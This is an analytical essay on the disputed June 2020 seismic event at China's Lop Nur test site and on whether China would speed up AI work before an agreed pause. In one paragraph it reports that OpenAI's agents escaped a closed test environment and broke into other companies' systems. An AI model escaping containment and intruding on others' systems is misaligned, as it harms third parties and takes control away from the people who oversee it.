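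It is unclear whether any other station recorded the event. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found it only in the data from Kazakhstan, according to Osugi. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), says that national monitoring stations also recorded it, but does not name them. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that they searched several geological databases and found no event at the test site that day.

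Often, very few stations detect a weak seismic event. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) reports that only two stations in the CTBTO's network could detect almost all the small tremors (below magnitude 3) at North Korea's test site. The lack of detections at other stations is therefore no sign that the Makanchi signal was false.

A larger earthquake on the same day is unrelated to the accusation. EMSC (2020), a European earthquake agency, lists it at magnitude 4.2 in northern Xinjiang, 80 minutes after the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez place it about 200 kilometres from Lop Nur and 10 kilometres underground, far deeper than any nuclear test shaft.

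### Explosion, earthquake or mine blast?

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and mostly produces compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the strength of the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes.

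On 22 June 2020 the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves. Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's work on seismology and verification, told NPR that this fits an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from one station, so a natural event was still possible. An earthquake sends out strong compressional waves and weak shear waves in some directions, and a station in one of those directions will record something that looks like an explosion. With stations on several sides, seismologists can see the whole pattern. Background noise also distorts the comparison between the two types of wave when the signal is weak.

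Mine blasts have a different signature because miners usually set off a row of charges in quick succession, a technique called ripple firing, and the overlapping waves leave a regular pattern in the record. Yeaw said that the 2020 signal did not fit a ripple-fired blast. That counts against an ordinary quarry blast but not against a single charge, which could have been set off for construction or a military experiment. In Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst (not the US energy secretary), said that a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" could have caused the shaking. He added that nothing published about the signal was unique to an explosion, to a nuclear device or to the Chinese test site.

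These sources are much easier to tell apart when the signal is strong. On 27 February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event occurred close to the test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared its waves with those of earlier earthquakes and China's old nuclear tests, and found that it resembled the earthquakes more. They had good recordings from central Asia and as far away as Alaska. The 2020 event shook the ground about a hundred times less.

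Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, tried to overcome this weakness by reprocessing the CTBTO network's data. The network's standard detector looks for ground motion that suddenly becomes stronger than in the preceding minutes. Kitov instead compared the recordings with the waveforms of 76 past events in the region. Events in nearly the same place produce similar waveforms, so this method can find events almost hidden by noise, including some roughly ten times weaker than the usual limit.

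The search covered 21 to 23 June and an area of about 580,000 square kilometres around Lop Nur. It found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, and most were in places already known for such activity, so Kitov attributes the majority to open-pit mining and other industry. Kitov does not identify any as a possible nuclear test.

This does little to disprove the accusation. Kitov had only the date from news reports, not the time Yeaw gave, and did not check for an event at 09:18. The comparison events also came from a catalogue that begins in 2003, so none was a Chinese nuclear test. Old tests would be better templates for finding a new one. Liang cites two specialists at the Livermore weapons laboratory who think such templates could let the network detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites.

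Small events are common in the region. Kitov counted thirty in three days. If they were spread evenly, one would occur within 100 kilometres of the test site about every two days. The real rate near Lop Nur is probably lower, because the events cluster elsewhere, and no analyst has reviewed them. Still, a small event near the site on a given day would not be a remarkable coincidence.

### From magnitude to yield

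For an explosion packed tightly in hard rock, seismologists often use a formula that links the magnitude, m, to the yield in kilotons, Y:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Putting in the measured magnitude of 2.75 gives:

log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = −2.27

Y is then 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons.

China's declared tests offer a rough check on the formula. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for those in the 1990s. The largest, in May 1992, yielded about 420 kilotons by Chinese accounts, for which the formula predicts magnitude 6.4. By the same formula, a magnitude of 4.9 corresponds to 4 kilotons, which is within the CIA's range for the last and smallest test. The formula therefore works reasonably well at Lop Nur, but this check covers only explosions hundreds of times larger than the alleged one.

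Extending the magnitude-yield formula to such a small event adds uncertainty. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude, which is easy to make with one station, would change the yield by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, giving a range of 2 to 14 tons. If magnitude fell by a full unit instead of 0.75 for every tenfold drop in yield below one kiloton, the estimate would be 20 tons. NORSAR's own estimate, as Osugi reports it, is 3 to 15 tons. Dando told NPR that the signal would correspond to perhaps tens of tons.

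The US figure of ten tons is within these limits. Ford quotes Yeaw as equating it with five tons of conventional explosive. The two numbers differ because a nuclear explosion uses more of its energy to melt and vaporise the surrounding rock, leaving less to shake the ground. Ford dates Yeaw's remark to 17 February, but the Hudson Institute's transcript of that day's event does not contain it.

Even the lowest of these estimates is too high for an experiment inside a steel containment vessel. The Soviet vessels could hold an explosion of at most 50 kilograms. The formula gives a magnitude of about 1.2 for an explosion of that size, even if it were set off in direct contact with rock.

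### What decoupling would add

The United States says the true yield was larger because China used decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large cavity. A device packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it when it explodes and sends out a strong wave. In a cavity, the hot gas spreads out first and presses on the walls more gently. If the pressure stays low enough for the walls to spring back without breaking, the wave is much weaker. The decoupling factor is the ratio of the true yield to the apparent yield.

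SWP multiplies the US estimate by 20 to 40, which gives 200 to 400 tons, and treats this as a minimum. The result depends heavily on both the estimate and the multiplier, as the table shows.

| Where the device exploded | Decoupling factor | Starting from 5.4 tons (formula) | Starting from 10 tons (US) | Starting from 3–15 tons (NORSAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in hard rock | 1 | 5 | 10 | 3–15 |
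| Long chamber, like a tunnel | 5–10 | 27–54 | 50–100 | 15–150 |
| Large round cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 110–220 | 200–400 | 60–600 |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 380 | 700 | 210–1,050 |

Most of these combinations fall short of the roughly 500 tons needed to show that boost gas ignites, so China probably would not have learned whether a modern primary worked.

The decoupling factors come from very few experiments. The factor of 70, measured in a salt dome, is the highest on record, according to the National Research Council study that Liang summarises. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the test, an American one in Mississippi called Sterling. The Soviet Union also set off a nuclear device in a salt cavity at Azgir, and Kitov writes that seismologists outside the country could not detect it. The National Research Council put the factor for hard rock at 20 to 40. Kitov's figure of 5 to 10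 for tunnel-like chambers comes from chemical explosions. The council also warned that a country planning a hidden test could not be sure in advance how well the cavity would muffle it.

Sources also disagree about the rock at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez say the site is well suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. Liang says China carried out its tests there in granite or other rock, which matches what is known of the tunnels and shafts of the 1990s. A dry salt lake is also very different from a salt dome, where the salt can be hundreds of metres thick. A decoupling factor of 70 is therefore hard to justify for Lop Nur, and 20 to 40 is a better upper range.

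Kitov estimates that fully hiding a one-kiloton explosion takes a spherical cavity with a radius of about 20 metres. The volume needed is proportional to the yield, so 200 to 400 tons would need a radius of about 12 to 15 metres. Workers would have to remove 6,700 to 13,400 cubic metres of rock, or roughly 18,000 to 35,000 tonnes of granite. Digging a tunnel five metres wide and high would produce the same amount over 270 to 540 metres. China has dug several tunnels at Lop Nur in recent years, so it could easily have removed this much rock, and the waste would not have stood out. It would be harder to keep a chamber 24 to 30 metres across from collapsing in broken rock.

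Ford suggests that a large steel vessel inside the cavity might weaken the signal further, but doubts that any vessel could hold an explosion of hundreds of tons. The United States built a 214-ton vessel in 1945, and even that would probably have broken apart in an explosion of 100 to 300 tons.

Kitov points out that in hard rock, vaporised material can escape to the surface through cracks, which would make the test easy to detect even if the seismic signal was faint. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding radioactive traces from June 2020. This is only mild evidence against a nuclear test, because a well-sealed explosion may leak nothing and the United States may have kept such a finding secret.

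### Did the cavity collapse?

The two signals, 12 seconds apart, are part of the case that China conducted a test. SWP argues that the first came from the explosion and the second from the cavity's roof collapsing. Science also mentions this possibility, but adds that two small earthquakes can occur just as close together.

The collapse theory fits poorly with the rest of the accusation. Muffling works best when the cavity's walls survive, so a chamber that fell in within seconds may not have reduced the signal by the full factor of 20 to 40. Yeaw did not mention a collapse. If the CTBTO's two locations are even roughly right, the events were too far apart to have occurred in the same cavity.

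SWP also argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because lawful weapon experiments with chemical explosives are smaller than that. This argument is circular, because the yield is only that large if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the American claim that this was a secret nuclear test. Without muffling, a few tons of ordinary explosive would be enough to produce the signal.

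### What the treaty's network can detect

On 6 February the CTBTO (2026) said that it had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, even after more detailed analysis. Eleven days later it reported the two small events. Osugi wonders why the organisation did not mention them at first. The most likely reason is that it was then responding to reports of tests in the hundreds of tons, and nobody had yet published a time to check. The two statements are compatible, because in the second the CTBTO said the events were far too small for its network's data to reveal their cause.

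By the formula, the network's limit of about 500 tons corresponds to magnitude 4.2. Kitov finds that the network's reviewed catalogue for the region around Lop Nur is complete down to about magnitude 4.0, or 250 tons. The alleged test was more than one magnitude unit below both limits. A one-kiloton explosion muffled by a factor of 20 to 40 would also fall below them, at magnitude 3.3 to 3.5.

The American criticism of the CTBTO is stronger on this point than on others. Yeaw recalled that after Trump's October 2025 announcement about testing, the organisation said its network could detect any test anywhere, and that it acknowledged limits only in February. However, its stated limit is for detection worldwide. National networks and researchers can detect much smaller events at places they watch closely, as Makanchi's recording shows, but they struggle to identify what those events were.

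### Satellite images

Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, including at Tunnel 5, where other analysts have noted a lot of activity since 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez call the result inconclusive. China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in this area without leaving visible marks. Two images three months apart would also not show any vehicles or cables that arrived after the first and left before the second.

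Images from later years show construction at the site, but they concern what China may be preparing, not what happened in June 2020. Zhao told NPR that China had enlarged its equipment areas and housing and dug at least one new tunnel. Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst, told Science that two recently drilled shafts were "most likely" for tests with a nuclear yield. SWP lists new roads, power lines and storage for high explosives, but notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites. All three countries carry out permitted experiments underground, which also need tunnels, power and explosives.

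### The American tunnel experiment

On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration imitated a decoupled nuclear test by setting off a chemical explosion in a tunnel, according to Trevithick. Scientists who know the size of the charge and the shape of the chamber can measure how much the chamber weakens the signal. That could narrow the range of decoupling factors for tunnels, which now depends partly on old Soviet data.

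Rodgers and Bermudez point out that the same agency used conventional explosives to study hidden low-yield tests between 2021 and 2023. They suggest that the results could explain why officials described the 2020 event much more definitely in 2026 than before. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group guesses in its column that AI analysis of seismic records played a part. The government has not confirmed either idea.

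Lawful experiments like these could also easily raise suspicion. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) reports that the United States has set off chemical explosives equivalent to as much as ten tons of TNT at its Nevada test site, enough to produce a signal like the one from June 2020. A foreign government that recorded such an explosion at a single station 720 kilometres away could have made the same accusation against the United States.

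### The likeliest explanations

On the published evidence, the explanations rank as follows, from most to least likely:

1. **A chemical explosion of a few tons.** This fits the strong compressional waves and needs no special cavity. Small industrial explosions are common in the region, and China may have been blasting tunnels or carrying out a permitted experiment at the site. The main evidence against it is Yeaw's confidence after seeing additional data. China has also not offered this explanation, though it would be an easy one to give.
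2. **A muffled nuclear test of tens to a few hundred tons.** China had reasons to want one and was expanding its test site, and American officials had voiced concern before the event. But the government has published no radioactive traces, no recording from a second station and no intelligence about that day.
3. **A small natural earthquake.** The region has many, and neither NORSAR nor the CTBTO rules one out. It ranks below an explosion because of the strong compressional waves and the time of day, when most of the events that Kitov found were probably industrial.
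4. **A weapon experiment that went wrong.** An American safety test in December 1957, called Coulomb-C, unexpectedly yielded 500 tons, as Rodgers and Bermudez recall. A Chinese accident of five to ten tons would match the signal without any muffling. But it would not match the American claim that China hid the test on purpose.

The first two explanations are close in likelihood, and their order depends on how the Americans found the event. If a spy or an intercepted message gave them the date and time, and they then found a signal at that moment, a nuclear test would be much more likely than anything else. If analysts found an odd signal first and looked for other evidence later, the signal adds little evidence for a test, because small events are common. At the Hudson Institute, a Japanese reporter asked Yeaw whether the conclusion rested on circumstantial evidence or on intelligence, and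 he declined to answer.

### What would settle the matter

China could do the most to settle the question, and with little effort. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that the China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers that outsiders mostly cannot use, and that Chinese seismologists must have recordings of the event. Recordings from stations on several sides of Lop Nur would show where the source was, how deep it was and whether the ground first moved outwards in every direction, as it does in an explosion. If the source was several kilometres deep, it was an earthquake. If it was a shallow explosion, it could have been chemical or nuclear, but China could then say what it had set off and show the site.

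The United States could publish more of its evidence. Science lists the kinds of evidence that could expose a small test: pictures of a containment vessel before workers installed it, intercepted conversations between weapon scientists, or radioactive particles collected by American aircraft. Of these, only the particles would be physical proof of a nuclear explosion, and other laboratories could check them.

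Osugi notes that if the CTBT were in force, the United States could ask China for clarification through the treaty organisation and then request an inspection. Inspectors could look for hidden cavities by measuring small changes in gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, or by sending artificial seismic waves into the ground. The CTBTO planned to try out such instruments in an exercise in Namibia this year.

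Inspectors look for radioactive gases that decay within weeks or months, so an inspection now would be harder than one in 2020. Some solid fission products last longer, such as ruthenium-106, which has a half-life of about a year. If there was a test in June 2020, roughly one per cent of its ruthenium-106 would remain today, while practically none would be left from China's declared tests. A drill sample from the right cavity could therefore still distinguish a test in 2020 from one in the 1990s. But inspectors would first have to find the cavity, which is difficult because the published locations are tens of kilometres apart.

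Governments could prevent the next dispute more easily than they can resolve this one. The treaty encourages members to announce chemical explosions of more than 300 tons, but that threshold is far too high to cover an event like this. A lower threshold at former test sites, with seismometers nearby, would remove most of the ambiguity. The neutrino study proposes a more direct check, which is to place a neutrino detector at the test site. Unlike a chemical explosion, a nuclear explosion releases a burst of neutrinos, which pass through rock almost unhindered. The detector could show that an announced explosion had no significant nuclear yield, without revealing anything about the experiment's design.

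## Would China rush before an AI pause?

If China had a year's notice of an AI pause, it would probably try to speed up its AI work, and so would the United States. But China would find it harder to make extra progress than it did with its last nuclear tests. In the 1980s its weapon designers tested less than once a year and could have tested more often, whereas its AI companies are already racing each other and are short of chips.

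### The inference from the test ban

The argument that China would treat an AI pause as it treated the test ban runs as follows:

1. In the early 1990s China's nuclear weapons were less advanced than America's.
2. China saw a limit coming. Its designers warned of a ban in 1986, and from 1993 negotiators were aiming for 1996.
3. It had a definite goal, a warhead small enough for its new missiles.
4. It tested faster until it had very probably reached that goal, and then it stopped and signed.
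5. China is now behind the United States in AI, and it would see an agreed pause coming.
6. It would again have something it wanted to finish first.

So China would hurry as soon as it knew the date, and would accept the pause once it had what it wanted.

The account of the 1990s mostly holds up, although China's new warheads would probably have been ready at about the same time without a ban. The forecast is much weaker because it generalises from one episode, and in the same decade the United States gave up tests that its own laboratories wanted. The forecast also assumes that a country can hurry AI development the way it can hurry a series of nuclear tests.

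### Who has compared the two

Hardly anyone who writes about AI pauses has made this argument. Writers who compare nuclear testing with AI mostly discuss inspections, or whether such treaties are possible at all.

The closest comparison is Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), which draws on the failed talks of 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements of how much doubt a government could live with, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects the same kind of dispute over AI training. The essay does not discuss China's last tests, but it suggests that a country that is behind may welcome monitoring,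 while the leading country resists if it thinks its lead could become permanent.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how nuclear inspectors worked and what AI treaties could borrow from them, but left aside most other questions about whether to seek such treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that cites the partial test ban of 1963 as a precedent. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher of MIRI described such precedents as a sign that governments have done similar things before, not that this treaty would be normal.

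Sceptics use the nuclear comparison to show why a pause would fail. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes these points among others:

- Governments limited nuclear weapons after Hiroshima had shown what they do, but would have to limit superintelligence before anyone had seen it.
- Companies did not sell nuclear weapons for profit, whereas AI is useful for programming, medicine and science.
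- A country needs only so much explosive power, but there is no level of intelligence at which it would have enough.
- Other countries would almost certainly notice a nuclear test, but they could miss AI training.

The last point is too strong, given the dispute over June 2020, but it holds for explosions of a kiloton or more. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* treats nuclear arms control as the right model for rules and thresholds but not for enforcement, and it asks whether Beijing would pause "while American firms held a lead".

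Supporters of a pause reply that sceptics misdescribe the proposal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, the supporter keeps explaining that the pause would be mutual, and the opponent keeps asking what China would do if only America paused. The supporter adds that China is losing the race and so has a reason to agree. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes the claim that the United States could not check whether China was slowing down too.

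Both sides are arguing about what happens after a pause begins, and they give much less attention to the months between the agreement and the start. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that if AI developers were confident a limit would expire on a known date, they could spend the time before that date preparing to speed up. The same reasoning applies to a known starting date.

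### What a developer could bring forward

Before the 1996 test ban, China could rush little besides its nuclear tests. An AI developer could rush several things before a pause, and some would be more useful than others once the pause began.

The most obvious thing to rush is a large training run, in which thousands of chips work together to produce a new model. A company could start its next run early, or make it bigger by taking chips away from customers. The benefit would depend on what the pause forbids. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, considers a ban on training above a set amount of computation. People could still use existing systems, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. Under such a rule, a model finished the day before the ban would stay useful for years. The test ban similarly left countries free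 to use designs they had already tested, and China has since built hundreds of warheads from a design it first tested in 1992.

A training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. A developer can copy the file, store it and run it on other chips without having to announce that it exists. A government could therefore enter a pause with a powerful model that nobody outside the country knew about. This is why Daley warns that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

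Chips would also be worth buying before a pause, because a country could use them to run its existing models during the pause and to train new ones afterwards. The closest real example comes from American export controls. In April 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, told the US government that delaying a planned rule on chip exports would give China "a window to smuggle chips via third countries". This was a prediction by a company that wanted the rule, so it doesn't prove that China rushed, but it describes the same incentive to buy before an expected shortage.

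Chips need buildings and electricity. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt centre would take 12 months. With a year's notice, a country could therefore build one, but with three months' notice it would have to rely on the data centres it already had.

Finally, a developer could hurry research, especially research done by AI systems themselves. Better training methods produce stronger models from the same chips, and a limit on computation does not stop anyone from looking for them. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, advance notice of a pause would most help whoever already has the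 best models, because those models would do the extra research.

### A worked illustration

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose a laggard is 8 months behind the leader, both normally progress at the same pace, and they agree to pause in 12 months. If the laggard progresses 50% faster during that year and the leader does not speed up, the laggard makes 18 months of normal progress instead of 12. It is then only 2 months behind when the pause begins.

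In general, the gap when the pause begins is

gap = 8 − (laggard's extra speed − leader's extra speed) × months of notice

where an extra speed of 0.5 means working half as fast again. The table gives the results in months of normal progress.

| Notice | Gap if only the laggard rushes | Gap if both rush | Gap if only the leader rushes | Extra progress by the leader if it rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
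| 3 months | 6.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 5 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 16 months | 0 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

Each country ends up in a better relative position by rushing, whatever the other does. With a year's notice, a leader that holds back risks seeing its lead shrink from 8 months to 2, and a laggard that holds back risks falling 14 months behind. If both rush, the gap stays at 8 months, but the pause begins with AI six months more advanced than it would otherwise have been. If the pause was meant to stop development before AI became dangerous, rushing has made both countries less safe without improving either's relative position.

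This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work), objects to describing the whole competition over AI this way. It argues that fast development raises risks for the country doing it and makes the opponent more likely to race. If governments give these drawbacks enough weight, holding back can become the better choice. The objection is sound, but it applies only if governments fear the technology more than they fear falling behind.

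The illustration probably overstates what a laggard could gain, because working 50 per cent faster is difficult. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an American–Chinese pause, the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. Working 50 per cent faster would therefore take 2.25 times as much computing power. A leading laboratory in the model already uses half its computing power to make its models more capable. Even if it stopped serving customers and stopped all safety research, it could only double that amount, which would make it about 41 per cent faster.

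Gan's follower is in an even weaker position. It starts six months behind, and at that point about 81 per cent of its progress comes from diffusion, meaning ideas and methods that spread from the leader, and the other 19 per cent comes from its own research. If it sped up its own research by 50 per cent, its total speed would rise by only about 9 per cent, and a year's notice would gain it roughly one month instead of six.

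Gan chose these numbers to fit a scenario, and nobody has measured the share of Chinese progress that comes from American work. A country that is behind could also copy faster, for instance by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. But if Gan is even roughly right, a Chinese rush would achieve little unless the American companies were rushing too and giving China more to copy.

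### Where AI differs from nuclear testing

China's designers had a clear goal, a warhead that would fit on the missile and explode with the expected force. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* distinguishes definite races, which have a finish line, from indefinite ones, which do not. The LessWrong sceptic's point seems right for AI, since a more capable model is always worth having.

AI development has no finish line, which weakens the forecast that China would stop after a rush more than the forecast that it would rush. In 1996 the government could tell its army that the main task was done, but an AI ministry could never say that and might keep asking to delay the pause. Developers may still have intermediate goals to reach before a pause, such as matching the best American models or building a system that can do AI research without human help.

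The outcome also depends on what governments believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical game between a frontrunner and a laggard. When both are confident that they can build superintelligence, and neither considers catastrophe bad enough, the laggard becomes desperate and races. A mutual pause is rational under more conditions when they are moderately uncertain whether anyone can build it, or when the winner would gain less. Rapid progress in 2026 has probably reduced that uncertainty, which makes a rush more likely now than it was two or three years ago. But if the same progress makes governments more afraid of catastrophe, it also pushes them towards a pause.

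A second difference is that a one-kiloton nuclear explosion is very hard to hide. China had to finish its large tests before the ban because other countries would have detected them afterwards. Specialists disagree about how easily AI training can be hidden. The LessWrong post says that a large run may look like ordinary data-centre activity unless inspectors stand behind the operators, and that better algorithms leave no physical trace. Daley calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, electricity and coordination. They are describing different things, since satellites can find a big data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing.

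A country has less reason to rush work that it can continue in secret during a pause. China would therefore have the most reason to bring forward its biggest training runs and chip purchases, and the least reason to hurry its research on algorithms. This should not reassure its rivals, because the easier it is to cheat during a pause, the smaller the rush before it will be and the less the pause will achieve.

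When China was testing nuclear weapons, Beijing could fix much of what held back its weapon designers by spending more, but its supply of advanced chips today depends partly on decisions in Washington. Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that the best chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, were five to eight times more powerful than the best from China's Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than two leading Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined. The United States could also tighten its export rules during the notice period, while China could do nothing similar to slow the Americans.

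The shortage of computing power could make a Chinese rush more dangerous, even if it also made the rush smaller. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) cites industry observers who say that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and concentrate on raw capability. A company rushing to finish a model before a deadline would have even less time for safety.

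China's weapons academy belonged to the state, did not compete with other Chinese academies and needed the leaders' approval to test more. Companies such as Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Minimax compete for customers, so they hurry without being told to. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of American laboratories, removing the contest for the prize eliminates over 90 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinated laboratories. Chinese companies are in a similar contest, so they probably can't go much faster. The Chinese government could still speed one up by giving it chips taken from several others. It could stop companies more easily than speed them up, since they already need official approval before they release a model.

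The test-ban argument concentrates on the country that is behind, but the leader may rush as well. The United States did so before the nuclear testing limits of 1958 and 1976, when it was ahead. American companies have more chips and better models to automate their research with, so they would probably get more out of a year's notice of an AI pause than Chinese companies would.

### The gap in late 2026

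China is behind in AI, but by less than it was in nuclear weapons in 1990. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into a single index. The best model on that index has been American since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The illustration's eight-month gap is therefore realistic.

Some recent figures suggest a smaller gap. Epoch AI also finds that the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, of the 35 tests Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies choose which of their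 results to publish, so these comparisons probably overstate how good Kimi K3 is. All these measures also leave out models that laboratories keep for their own use, and those models would matter a great deal in a pause.

### What Beijing has said

Chinese leaders speak of control and cooperation, not of slowing down. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged that AI remain "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews summarized their positions in the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

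On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

China is also building its own international AI body, which it promoted in July. The body will have its headquarters in Shanghai and staff from Chinese ministries. Euronews reports that it is open to countries that Western-led AI summits have left out. At the same conference, Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" for all countries. Promoting wider access to AI does not clearly suggest that China is preparing to stop developing it.

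These statements would be compatible with a pause or with a rush, because humans can stay in control of a quickly advancing technology, at least for a time. China's early promises about the test ban were similarly general, and it named a date for its own halt only when one test remained. If Chinese officials are asked for a pause, naming a date would be the sign that they intend to stop.

Some Chinese scholars suspect that American calls for restraint serve American companies. In June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report that called on the leading laboratories to slow or temporarily pause their most advanced research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that only days earlier the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Chinese negotiators had a similar worry about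 loopholes in the test ban.

### What Americans have proposed

The American debate is mostly about slowing down, and few of the people who run the companies support a full stop. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

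A security failure partly explains the letter's timing. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

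In a September essay, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

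In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first, and wants the United States to keep its chip controls while it talks to China.

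In December Amodei said he would support a pause only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that he also warned against the United States delaying alone. The two positions are consistent if he thinks such a freeze is unlikely.

A slowdown that leaves the chip controls in place would be unattractive to Beijing because it would hold China at a disadvantage it could no longer overcome. Anthropic argued in May that democracies must lead in AI and should decide "not to make it easier" for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares such writing to religious dogma that nobody inside the company questions. Whether or not that is fair, a Chinese official who read Anthropic's essays would have good reason to want as much progress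 as possible before signing anything.

No government has proposed a date for an AI pause, so nobody has a deadline to beat. But in 1986 China's weapon designers cited the possibility of a ban when they asked for more tests. Chinese AI researchers could cite the July letter in the same way to ask for more chips.

### Designs that would weaken the incentive

**Short notice.** In the illustration, cutting the notice from 12 months to 3 cuts the laggard's gain from 6 months to 1.5. Nobody has built a large data centre in as little as three months, so companies could use only the chips they had already installed. But ten weeks were enough for the American burst of tests in 1958, with most of the devices already in preparation. A company with a large training run ready to start would be in the same position.

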